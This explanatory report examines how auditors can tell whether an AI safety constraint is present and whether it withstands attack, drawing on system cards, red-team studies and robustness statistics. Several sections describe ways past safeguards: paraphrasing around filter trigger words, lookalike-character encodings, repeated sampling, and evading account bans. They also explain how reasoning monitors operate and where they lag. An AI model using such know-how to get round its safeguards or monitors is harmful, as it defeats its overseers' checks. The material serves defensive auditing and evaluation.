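# Whether an AI safety constraint is present and whether it withstands attack

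## Safety constraints, audits and attackers

A safety constraint is a rule about what an AI system must not do or help with. Companies that build chatbots and other systems on large language models (programs that learn from huge collections of text to produce writing, code and actions) adopt many such rules. For example, a system must not help with biological weapons, write working malware or move a customer's money without permission. A rule has no effect unless a mechanism, called a safeguard, enforces it. Most systems on the market have several safeguards.

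Auditors can check whether an AI system's safeguards exist and are switched on, and whether they still work when someone tries to defeat them. It is easy to mistake a finding that safeguards are present for a finding that they withstand attack.

### Rules and what enforces them

The difference between a constraint and a safeguard is easiest to see when a developer publishes both, as Anthropic did for the cybersecurity rules of its model Claude Fable 5. The constraint is a list of prohibited uses, which includes ransomware, the sabotage of power and water systems, and the development of malware. The safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that run alongside the model and block dangerous requests. Anthropic presents the list as the current intended behaviour of the classifiers, so it shows what the company wants them to block but not how often they succeed.

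The safeguard also blocks more than the rule prohibits. Anthropic tunes the classifiers to block some harmless and low-risk requests, which it calls a safety margin, and it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The wider margin lets fewer dangerous requests through but causes more refusals of harmless ones, known as over-refusal.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, advises developers in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* to turn rules from their usage policies into requirements for safeguards. For instance, a rule that users may not carry out malicious cyberattacks with the model becomes a requirement that safeguards must prevent users from doing so. A ban takes effect when the company publishes it, but the company meets the requirement only if its safeguards stop people. The institute therefore suggests adding which people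 the company has in mind and what it assumes about them.

### The layers of a deployed system

Engineers call safeguards layers because a harmful request has to get past one after another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) publicly describes, in detail, the layers used for a model the company released in September 2026.

Refusal training is the safeguard inside the model. The developer trains the model on harmful requests until it declines them. For Astra, OpenAI added adversarial training, which includes examples of attempts to trick the model into complying.

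Input and output filters are separate programs around the model. OpenAI runs two in sequence to catch misuse. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation involves cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. If it does, a slower reasoning model compares the response with a catalogue of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds a classifier that monitors the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it writes. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the reply and runs another check to determine whether it can continue.

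Some monitors read the model's reasoning. Many models write out their intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. OpenAI's monitor examines these steps and the model's actions, mainly to detect when the model does something the user did not ask for, such as deleting files nobody mentioned. It can pause or end a conversation, but it runs alongside the model, and OpenAI warns that harm can happen before it intervenes. The monitor also does not cover Astra in one of OpenAI's programming interfaces.

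Access controls determine who may use which version of a system. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields have to apply for Mythos. Such an arrangement can greatly change what a model will do. OpenAI reports that Astra completed 2.4% of tasks requiring a proof-of-concept exploit (a working demonstration that a software flaw is dangerous) under the ordinary safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for cyber defenders, so the ordinary safeguards were blocking an ability the model already had.

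The AI Security Institute sorts these mechanisms by purpose. System safeguards stop people who have access to the system from getting harmful behaviour out of it. Access safeguards keep out people who would misuse it. Maintenance safeguards keep the other safeguards effective as new attacks appear. Anthropic's public scheme for collecting reports of possible ways around Fable 5's cyber safeguards is an example of this third type.

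With so many layers, a test result is hard to interpret without knowing which ones were running. OpenAI ran the main jailbreak tests in its card on the model alone, without the classifiers that protect the public product, and states that they measure only one layer. Such results may understate the strength of the whole system, but they do not show how much the other layers add.

### Two kinds of attack

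A jailbreak is user input designed to get past an AI system's safeguards. A prompt injection is a set of instructions meant to redirect an AI system, hidden in content the system reads, such as a web page or an email.

The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but often the victim in a prompt injection, as when an office worker's AI assistant opens a message that contains a stranger's hidden commands. Usage varies, and OpenAI and the US standards agency NIST (2025) also speak of "direct" prompt injection, where the text comes from the user, and call the hidden kind "indirect".

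### Audits, checklists, red teams and system cards

Four kinds of work produce most of what outsiders know about safeguards, and they often feed into one another.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards. It divides the work into verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or company. It envisages auditors as independent firms and non-profits with access to confidential material. Users, policymakers, investors and insurers, among others, would rely on the results.

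For the most advanced AI, this kind of auditing is still largely a plan. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, with higher levels requiring the auditor to rely less on the company's word. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and judge that the top two are not yet feasible.

A compliance checklist is a list of requirements that someone marks as met or unmet. Regulators, standards bodies and large customers write these lists, and a company's own compliance staff or an outside assessor fills them in. Managers and buyers like them because they are quick to read and make suppliers easy to compare. An audit may use a checklist as one of its tools, but Brundage and colleagues warn that AI auditing could be reduced to a "checkbox exercise".

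Red teaming is testing a system by having people or programs try to make it fail. NIST describes it as a structured effort, often using adversarial methods, to find flaws, unforeseen behaviour and possibilities for misuse. The attackers may be the developer's own staff, outside specialists or other AI systems. OpenAI used all three on Astra. The outside specialists included four private red-teaming companies, which received more information than an ordinary customer gets, such as which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. The developer is the first to rely on the findings, since it has to fix the weaknesses testers find, and everyone else usually gets a summary.

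That summary tends to appear in a system card, the developer's published report on a model's testing and safeguards. "Model card" is the older, shorter name, and Brundage and colleagues observe that in practice the two labels cover much the same documents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, describes how the company released one model in two forms with different levels of safeguards. Customers, journalists, researchers and officials all read these cards, often because they have no other source. The developer writes the cards and decides what to include, and it can have good reasons for leaving things out. OpenAI, for instance, calls the safeguards part of the Astra card a public summary of an internal report and withholds details that might help an attacker.

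### The lock and the chatbot

An insurer asks a landlord whether the front door has a lock. The landlord turns the key, tries the handle and correctly answers "yes". This test is good evidence that the door has a lock, but it doesn't show whether a burglar could pick it. To find that out, someone who knows how to pick locks has to try. The result will depend on how skilled they are and how long they have, since a lock that stops a teenager with a hairpin may take a locksmith only a minute to open.

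Suppose a chain of hardware shops puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about tools, paint and garden chemicals. The chain's instructions to the chatbot include a rule against helping anyone make a weapon. The underlying model has been trained to refuse harmful requests, and a filter checks each reply before the customer sees it. An inspector finds the rule in the configuration, confirms that the filter is running, and types a blunt request for help with a weapon, which the chatbot declines. The inspector now has good reason to report that the rule is present.

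Someone else spends a weekend attacking the same chatbot. They reword the request, split it across many innocent-looking messages, and change approach after studying each refusal. Whether the chatbot has given usable help by Sunday evening is evidence about a different claim, that the rule holds. The inspector's visit provides almost no evidence for that claim, which is also incomplete until it names the attackers and their budget, because robustness depends on who is attacking.

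A failed attack does not show that safeguards exist, either. If the shop had chosen a small model that knows nothing about weapons, the weekend visitor would have failed to get weapons information even with no rule or filter in place. Anyone who wants to know whether the safeguards exist still has to check for them directly.

An audit that checks only whether a safety constraint is present can miss differences in how well it withstands attack. OpenAI trained both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to refuse harmful cybersecurity requests, so an inspector would record refusal training as present in each. But on a set of cyber jailbreak tests reported in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Part of that difference may come from the choice of tests, since OpenAI explains in the system card that the fixed jailbreak prompts it reports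 there were designed to defeat earlier models.

### Decisions that rest on these documents

Release decisions already depend on evidence about safeguards. Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" on its own cybersecurity scale, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested the protections. The company's Safety Advisory Group then used the internal safeguards report in making its recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient for a public launch. These decision-makers had the full report, including the results of attack testing, but a customer deciding a month later whether to build on Astra has only the public card.

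According to Brundage and colleagues, people choosing which AI system to license usually combine the AI company's own assessments with those of third parties. The company knows its system well but has a stake in the result. Third parties may have no stake in it, but they often lack the access needed to judge the risk. Neither kind of assessment necessarily includes an attempt to break the system's safety constraints.

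Brundage and colleagues write that people outside AI companies lack a reliable way "to verify that promised technical safeguards exist". Read literally, this phrase covers only whether a safeguard is present. Their definition of verification is broader and includes claims about how well a safeguard works, so an audit of the kind they propose could check either, depending on what the company has claimed and which claim the auditor decides to check.

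Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments include audit requirements in public procurement, with the strictest terms for fields such as health and defence. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI systems by attacking them, suggests that a shared minimum standard for safeguards could become a condition of public contracts. Until now, according to FAR.AI, AI companies have described their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a model with the one before it. Buyers can learn from this whether a supplier has improved, but little about how its product compares with a rival's. When FAR.AI attacked the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions, the estimated cost of breaking them differed by more than a hundredfold. All four models had safeguards, so a purchasing officer who asked only whether safeguards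 were present would not have learned of this difference.

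## What it means for a constraint to be present

A company that tells a customer "we have a safeguard against that" could be making any of at least five claims, each of which needs different evidence. From weakest to strongest, the claims are that a policy calls for the safeguard, that someone has built it, that it is switched on in this deployment, that all relevant traffic passes through it, and that it acts on plain violations of the rule.

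### From a written policy to a working safeguard

A document is enough to show that a policy calls for a safeguard. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists blocking safeguards and monitoring among the ways the company manages risk. A customer can learn from this what OpenAI intends, but not whether a particular product has a particular filter today.

A company can produce the filter's code, the trained classifier or a demonstration on a test machine to show that the safeguard has been built, but customers' requests may still never reach it.

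To show that a constraint is switched on, evaluators need the dated live configuration of a named product and version, because engineers can turn filters off for a test or a particular customer. Testers often ask them to. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the institute disabled the cyber safeguards OpenAI had built for the models before setting them to attack a simulated company network, and that the results therefore do not reflect public deployment.

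A filter can be on and still miss some requests. The hardware chain's chatbot might have a filter on its website and none in its phone app. To check, an auditor needs a list of every route by which a request can reach the model, and logs or test requests for each one. Companies have to do similar work for their staff's use of models. When OpenAI introduced stricter safeguards for internal use of GPT-6 Astra, it paused the workloads that did not comply until it could make them comply.

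The strongest claim of presence is that the safeguard acts on plain violations, which are requests that break the rule openly, without disguise or tricks. The evidence for this is a set of such requests and a record of what happened to each. In this report, a constraint is present only if its safeguard exists, is on wherever the rule applies, and acts on plain violations. A written policy is not strictly required, but without one an auditor has no agreed account of what counts as a violation.

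Evidence for the strongest claim does not by itself establish the others. If the chatbot declines a blunt request for help with a weapon, the inspector knows that something stopped that request on that route, but doesn't yet know whether the filter or the model stopped it, or what would happen in the phone app.

### Safeguards with no code to inspect

A filter is a separate program, so an inspector can find it in the configuration, read its logs, and turn it off to see what changes. Training a model to refuse weapons requests adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that also produce everything else it writes, so there is no separate component to inspect. Training records show that the developer tried to teach refusal, but later training can weaken it, so an auditor has to infer its presence from how the current version behaves.

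Evidence that a model internally distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones may not show that a safety constraint is present. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) took six models that refused at least 91% of harmful requests and trained them further on 100 harmful examples each. Refusals fell to 6% or less. The team had also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on each original model to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. In the damaged models, the probe still scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one between 75% and 99.5% of the time, so the information remained even though the models had almost stopped acting on it.

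Lee and colleagues also examined three base models, which had no safety training. These models separated the two kinds of prompt almost as well as their safety-trained versions did. A signal for harmfulness inside a model may therefore come from its training on ordinary text.

*BioRefusalAudit* (2026) proposes using a model's internals to distinguish shallow refusals from deep ones. The four biosecurity benchmarks it reviews cannot do this because they measure only outputs or completed tasks. For now, behaviour is the main evidence that a trained refusal is present, and four cases show that this evidence is easy to misread.

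### A missing layer behind a working one

DNA synthesis companies screen customers' orders for dangerous sequences. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, has a benchmark that asks an AI agent to get past this screening, which a safe model should refuse to do.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the organisation's tests of several versions of OpenAI's model on this benchmark before the model's public release on 17 November. The versions shared the same model checkpoint but had different safeguards. One version, called "railfree", had neither the outside classifiers nor the learned habit of refusing.

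| Version tested | Biology classifiers | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, three production configurations | On | 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, early variant | Off | 2.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, updated variant | Off | 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, railfree | Off | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, earlier pre-release version | Off | 100% |

SecureBio received access on 26 October and reported its preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated configurations on 6 November, including a version that refused every request with the classifiers off. The production versions refused 100% of requests both before and after the repair, so testing only those versions would not have shown that the model's own refusals on this task had almost vanished.

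Whether the constraint was present depends on which claim the auditor is checking. The rule against helping people evade screening was in force in the production versions, at least for these requests, but the claim that the model itself refuses them was false for the early variant. A company that describes its defences as layered is claiming that each layer itself stops such requests. SecureBio says the inner layer, the model's own refusals, matters because someone might jailbreak the classifiers or OpenAI might disable them for trusted users.

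The railfree version scored 69.8% on the benchmark, which makes the other results easier to interpret. The underlying model could do much of the benchmark, so the refusals were blocking an ability it had.

Even with such good access, the testers had to decide what counted as a refusal. In some cases, the early variant swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one but kept helping with ways to evade screening. The swap reduces the direct danger, but SecureBio warns that a user could apply the same help to a harmful sequence. An auditor who counted these swaps as refusals would have reported a higher figure than 2.1%.

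The updated variant's perfect score is also limited evidence, because SecureBio reported a failure on this benchmark, OpenAI changed the model, and SecureBio then ran the benchmark again. The score shows that the model now refuses these requests, but OpenAI could have achieved it with either a broad or a narrow improvement. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the model's system card, reports that OpenAI adjusted refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after it saw jailbreak resistance get worse, which may or may not be the same change.

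Most outsiders cannot ask for a version with the classifiers off. LatchBio, a biology software company that tests commercial models from outside, could tell a block at the programming interface from a refusal the model reached after reasoning. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, GPT-5.5 refused 40% of routine biology tasks at the interface and 4% after reasoning. But LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* explains that a developer may have several kinds of filter behind that interface, and that an outsider sees only a single block with little sign of its cause.

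### A model that refuses everything

A chatbot that declines every request, or whose server has crashed, will pass any test that contains only forbidden requests. To show that a safeguard responds to violations of the rule, the tester also has to send harmless requests and see whether the system answers them.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, measured how misleading a test can be without these controls. They gave four small open models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. They then sent the same requests in disguise, with letters replaced by lookalike characters and a surrounding template that told the model the text was encoded. Their main measure is the harm gap:

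harm gap = share of harmful requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

A model that refuses everything has a harm gap of zero, as does a model that refuses nothing.

| Model | Plain: harmful refused | Plain: harmless refused | Plain: harm gap | Disguised: harmful refused | Disguised: harmless refused | Disguised: harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 82 points | 99% | 99% | 0 points |
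| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 81 points | 91% | 30% | 61 points |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 79 points | 93% | 48% | 45 points |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 37 points | 91% | 63% | 28 points |

A tester who sent only the disguised harmful requests would rank Llama first because it refused 99% of them, even though it no longer distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. The same tester would find Mistral about as safe as the others, but Mistral refused barely a third of the harmful requests when they were written in plain English.

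To separate the effect of the template from that of the strange characters, Zhang and colleagues put the template around ordinary text. Llama refused 83% of the harmless requests, up from 10%, so most of the effect came from the template. For Qwen, the template made almost no difference, and the effect came from the strange characters.

A model may also refuse simply because it cannot read the request. Mistral refused everything for this reason when the team tried another disguise, a mathematical bold alphabet. Llama kept a harm gap of 18 points under that disguise, so its complete collapse under the earlier one depended on the encoding as well as the model. The team tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and makes no claim about the most advanced systems.

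The researchers also list twelve faults they found in their own measurements, six of which made models look safer than they were. In one case, the AI judge counted a reply that merely repeated the encoded text as a refusal. They suspect that broken safety tests tend to show no successful attacks, and that nobody looks for bugs when the results are good.

An auditor needs harmless controls to find out what the system is responding to. Customers complain about a chatbot that refuses everything, so its owner has a strong incentive to loosen it. If it never had a working rule about weapons, weapons requests will then get through. The controls are therefore relevant to safety even if refusing too much is itself only a problem of usefulness. Zhang and colleagues take no position on whether models should refuse all encoded text, since few legitimate users send it.

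Some biology tests already include the controls. BioTIER, which SecureBio presents in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, checks both that a model refuses hazardous questions and that it answers harmless ones. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones. The best models refuse over 90% of high-risk prompts. A yes-or-no entry for "safeguard present" would hide this difference, so an auditor should report both rates and state in advance what rate counts as a pass.

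### A rule about wording

A safeguard can distinguish between requests and still respond to the wrong features of them. LatchBio tested 16 combinations of models and the software that runs them as agents. Nearly all of them refused routine research more often than tasks designed to be dangerous. The routine tasks were full of words like "pathogen", while many of the dangerous ones concealed their purpose. LatchBio concludes that the safeguards were reacting to surface text. The low refusal rates on dangerous tasks partly reflect how well the safeguards withstand concealment, so the refusals of routine work are better evidence of what triggers them.

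*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) examined a much simpler safeguard, a filter that refuses any message matching one of eight patterns based on well-known attack phrases. The filter screened messages to a dummy chatbot built for the experiment. In a first test with 17 fixed probes, it eliminated all successful jailbreaks and leaks of the system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions to the chatbot.

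Maiorano then assembled a wider set of 60 attack templates and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write five paraphrases of each, 300 in all. Maiorano instructed Gemini to keep the intent of each attack but avoid the trigger words. The filter blocked 4 of the 20 original jailbreaks (20%) and 5 of their 100 paraphrases (5%). It blocked 2 of the 8 original attempts to extract the system prompt (25%) and none of their 40 paraphrases.

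Suppose the operator's policy was "the chatbot must not follow jailbreaks". The results from the 17 fixed probes would suggest that this rule was present, but in the wider set the filter missed four out of five jailbreaks even in their original wording. The rule in place was "refuse messages that match these eight patterns". That rule was present and worked as written, but it was a poor substitute for the policy.

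The drops of 15 and 25 percentage points don't reliably estimate how often a real attacker would get past the filter. The experiment used only eight originals, and Maiorano checked only 15 of the 300 paraphrases by hand to see whether they kept their intent. The paraphraser was also told to avoid certain words, and a filter that looks for those words will do worse without them. The experiment is still good evidence of what the filter was matching.

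It is also weak evidence about trained refusals. Maiorano put a real Gemini model behind the same filter, found identical block rates, and concluded that the model's own safety training added nothing measurable. But he counted a block only when the reply contained a stock refusal phrase or the server returned certain error codes. If Gemini refused in other words, the test may have missed it.

The same study also shows how an unrelated control can be mistaken for a safeguard. One of the dummy chatbots had no phrase filter, only usage limits, including a cap of five requests per second. In the first test it too showed no successful jailbreaks, because the probes arrived so fast that the cap cut them off. In an early full-speed run of the paraphrase test, this chatbot and the fully defended one blocked 98–100% of attacks. When Maiorano slowed the requests, the figures fell to 0% and 10%, respectively.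 Harmless messages sent at full speed would have revealed the mistake, since the cap would have stopped them too.

The fully defended chatbot had other protections, such as a login check for its tools and a scrubber that removed passwords from replies, but none of them blocked any of the test messages. The messages went to the ordinary chat page, which the login check did not cover, and the scrubber only edited replies. A checklist would have shown several safeguards, but only the phrase filter refused messages.

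A presence test should therefore include several wordings of each violation. "Help me make a bomb" and "I'd like instructions for building an explosive device" are both plain violations of a rule against weapons help. If someone chooses words because the filter failed to catch them, the test is measuring robustness. Maiorano's paraphrases fall near this boundary because Gemini had to avoid the trigger words but wasn't shown the filter or its responses.

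### Present for some users and absent for others

Access programmes such as Daybreak Blue relax safeguards for approved users, but developers can also tighten them for others. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to apply a stricter refusal boundary to users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk, and another set of limits to users it knows or predicts to be under 18.

An auditor who finds a safeguard missing in one of these settings has to check whether the rule applies there. If a company allows approved security researchers to write exploits, turning off the exploit filter for them is consistent with its rules. If the filter is also off for the general public because an engineer copied the wrong settings, the constraint is absent where it should be present. The two configurations could look identical, so the auditor needs a written statement of who may do what to tell them apart.

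A constraint found in one product may therefore be absent from another. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for life-science research, has its own sections on access and safeguards. A buyer of that model should check those sections, even if the Astra card describes similar protections.

The safeguards an auditor encounters can also depend on the account and how it is used. An adult's account will not normally trigger the protections for teenagers. If an auditor sends a hundred weapons requests from one account, the company's systems may treat the auditor as a high-risk user and provide a stricter model than the public gets. The auditor therefore needs accounts of each relevant kind and a way to learn from the company whether it has flagged any of them.

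### What a good presence test contains

A useful finding from a presence test of the hardware chain's chatbot might read: "On 3 December, the version on the public website, used from ordinary adult accounts, refused 97 of 100 openly worded requests for help with weapons and 4 of 100 harmless questions about the same tools and chemicals. With the filter off, the model refused 71 of the weapons requests. We did not test the phone app."

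Each part of that invented finding guards against one of the mistakes above. The date, version and account type specify the configuration tested. The harmless questions rule out blanket refusal, and the result with the filter off shows how much the model contributes without it. The tester should also vary the wording, send requests slowly enough to avoid usage limits, and check that the underlying model can do the forbidden task. The company needs to repeat the test after a model update, because GPT-6 Astra's perfect refusal rate did not carry over to the early version of GPT-6.2.

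The finding should also include the admission about the phone app. SecureBio commits, in its published principles for assessing models, to stating publicly when it had too little access to judge some aspect of a model's abilities or safety. An auditor who cannot turn off the filter can still report that the chatbot refuses plain violations, but cannot say which safeguard is responsible.

The finding does not show how long the chatbot would withstand the weekend attacker, but the three weapons requests that got through suggest it might not be long.

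## What it means for a constraint to be robust

Nobody can test the claim that the hardware chain's chatbot "is robust", because the claim leaves out who is attacking and how long they have. A testable version might be: "As of 5 December, a person with no training in chemistry who spends a weekend on the public website has less than a 5% chance of getting weapons instructions that would work." It includes a constraint, a class of attackers, a budget, a criterion for success and a date. Robustness is a relation among these five things, and changing any of them can make a true claim false. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, observe that without a stated threat model, claims about a defence are often either impossible or trivially easy to disprove.

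### The highest chance of a violation

For a given constraint, success criterion and date, the robustness of a system against a class of attackers depends on this quantity:

V(b) = the maximum of P(a), over all attacks a in A with cost(a) ≤ b

| Symbol | Meaning | In the chatbot example |
|---|---|---|
| a | One complete plan of attack, including how the attacker reacts to each refusal | Rewording a request until the filter misses it |
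| A | Every attack this class of attackers can mount on the stated date | Whatever an untrained person could think of or look up by 5 December |
| cost(a) | What the plan uses up | Hours of work |
| b | The budget | One weekend |
| P(a) | The chance that the plan produces at least one output that meets the success criterion | The chance of getting instructions that would work |
| V(b) | The chance of success for the best plan within the budget | Below 5%, if the claim is true |

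A lower V(b) means a more robust constraint. V(b) never falls as the budget b grows, because an attacker with a larger budget can always use only part of it.

Many published tests report something else, the average violation rate on a fixed list of prompts:

M = [P(x₁) + P(x₂) + … + P(xₙ)] / n

Here x₁ to xₙ are the n prompts on the list, and P(xᵢ) is the chance that sending xᵢ once produces a violation. Suppose the chatbot always refuses 199 of the 200 prompts on a list and always answers the other one. M is then 0.5%, but an attacker who knows the prompt that works has a 100% chance of success.

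The two kinds of figure can differ widely for image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) planted mislabelled images in the training data of a defended classifier. In one setting, a standard attack succeeded on 36.82% of the ordinary images that the model had classified correctly. The audit's attack, which tried to make the model give the planted images their true labels, succeeded on 91.10% of them. The planted images were chosen because they were likely to expose weaknesses, so the second figure can't be used to predict how often an attack would succeed on ordinary images. But an auditor who saw only the average would not know that such weaknesses were possible.

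Testers can rarely calculate V(b), because they cannot try every attack. The best attack they find gives a lower bound: if it works 30% of the time within the budget, V(b) is at least 30%. An upper bound requires a proof that no allowed attack can exceed it. Such proofs exist for some image classifiers when the attacker may change each pixel only slightly. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues) explains that researchers studying language models almost always let the attacker type anything, and it offers little hope of building defences on comparable foundations. A failed attack on a chatbot is therefore evidence that V(b) is low only to the extent that the attackers were good.

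### Five hundred tries

Suppose that an attack on the chatbot succeeds 0.5% of the time per try. Each try fails with probability 0.995. If the tries are independent, all 500 fail with probability 0.995^500, or about 8%, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.995^500 ≈ 92%

The attacker reaches better than even odds on the 139th try. A tester who made only one try would most likely see a refusal.

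Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found that repetition alone can greatly increase how often harmful requests succeed. They sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model. None succeeded when each was tried once, but 50% did when each was tried 100 times, according to an AI judge that checked whether answers were specific and convincing. The true figure may be lower, because some of the answers were incoherent or off the subject, and picking the best of 100 gives a judge many chances to make a mistake.

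The 92% figure also assumes that tries are independent. Suppose instead that half of all weapons requests succeed 1% of the time and the other half never succeed. The average is still 0.5% per try, but 500 tries at each request now succeed on only about 50% of requests, which is nearly all of the first half. In the extreme case, where one request in 200 always succeeds and the others never do, 500 tries at a request are no better than one.

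Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give a formula for the cases in between. They assume that each request has its own success rate, that tries at the same request are independent, and that the rates follow a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The chance that N tries at a randomly chosen request all fail is then:

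Γ(α+β) Γ(β+N) / [Γ(β) Γ(α+β+N)]

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The average success rate per try is α/(α+β), so α = 0.5 and β = 99.5 give 0.5%. At least one of 500 tries then succeeds about 59% of the time. When the number of tries N is large, the chance that every try fails shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N^α. A small α means that many requests are almost immune, so extra tries raise the attacker's chance of success only slowly.

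Attacks differ in how much they gain from repeated tries, so a ranking based on single tries can mislead. Feng and colleagues found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the 15th. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recommends that evaluators fix the number of attempts in advance. Otherwise, a tester could stop at whatever number makes the product look best.

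All these calculations apply only to an attacker who repeats one method blindly. If the one attempt in 200 that succeeds is a particular wording of the same request, an attacker who tries all 200 wordings is certain to find it. An attacker who learns from each refusal may also improve, so the chance of success can rise faster than the simple formula predicts.

Account bans also change the answer. If the chain bans an account after ten attempts, an attacker has a 4.9% chance of succeeding with one account and needs 50 accounts to make 500 attempts. Each attempt is as likely to succeed as before, but repeated attempts are harder to make. How much harder depends on how difficult it is to open another account.

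*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing for jailbreaks and for ways around bans separately. During the main test, red teamers keep their accounts, but each time the system would have banned them, the evaluators add a penalty to the time they have spent. A second team works out how large the penalty should be by looking for ways around the identity checks. This way, bans still count as an obstacle but don't end the search for jailbreaks early.

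### What counts as success

An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on what counts as success. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates harmful requests into languages with little training data. When they counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, the attack worked in 96.0% of cases. When they used an AI judge and counted only specific and convincing answers, it worked in 2.7%. For one of the three models, 31 of the 50 final answers only translated the request back into English.

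The criterion also has to specify how many attempts must succeed. *The Great Pretender* (2026) distinguishes a rule that counts a request as broken if any attempt succeeds from a rule that requires every attempt to succeed. An attack that works 90% of the time, tried ten times, almost always passes the first rule but passes the second only 35% of the time. For weapons instructions, the first rule is the right one, because the attacker needs them only once. The second is more useful for measuring how dependable an attack is.

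Some cases are hard to classify under any rule. Rando and colleagues describe a user who asks a model to repeat a harmful text they have just typed in. The output is harmful, but the attacker has gained nothing. This would count as a successful attack under a criterion based on forbidden words, but not under one based on useful new help.

### Assuming the attacker knows the design

A static test uses a fixed list of attacks written without regard to the safeguard, whereas an adaptive attacker studies the safeguard and changes method in response. To imitate an adaptive attacker, testers have to decide how much the attacker knows. The standard answer in cryptography since the nineteenth century has been to assume that the attacker knows everything about the system except the secret key.

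August Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for military ciphers in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883). The second is that the system must not require secrecy and can fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The system here means the tables, codebooks and machines, but not the key, which the correspondents should be able to change at will. If too many people held secret equipment, the enemy might capture it in any battle. The mathematician Claude Shannon put the principle as "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, gives the modern form, that security must depend only on the choice of keys and everything else should be treated as public knowledge.

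Kerckhoffs also had to answer people who argued that a cipher only needs to hold for three or four hours, because wartime orders don't matter for longer than that. He replied that some secrets must last longer, such as a besieged commander's message to the army coming to the rescue, and that an enemy who has broken one message can immediately read every later message in the same key. The second reply also applies to universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a domain. An expert may need weeks to find the first one, but using it again may take a minute.

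Testers should assume that the attacker knows how an AI system's safeguards work, because most safeguards have nothing that works like a cryptographic key. Carlini and colleagues accept that a defence may hold a small secret, provided the defender can easily replace it and attackers cannot extract it by querying the system. But a developer cannot quickly replace what a model has learned in refusal training, and attackers can learn about a filter by seeing which messages it blocks. A company doesn't have to publish the design, since it can give red teamers details that it leaves out of its system card.

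A robustness test should state how much access the attackers had to the model. Customers of the hardware chain will never see the model's weights, so testers who do see them could exaggerate the danger. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who can inspect the whole model, attackers who see the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, and attackers who see only its final text. A constraint that holds against the first group should also hold against the other two, but holding against attackers who see only the text is no evidence that it would hold against the first group.

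### How image researchers learned to test

Researchers learned to insist on adaptive tests through years of work on adversarial examples, inputs altered so that a machine-learning system gets them wrong. Typically, someone changes the pixels of a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and the classifier mistakes a cat for a lorry. Many teams proposed defences, but *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that in 2017 hardly any of these teams tested their defences against attacks designed to defeat them.

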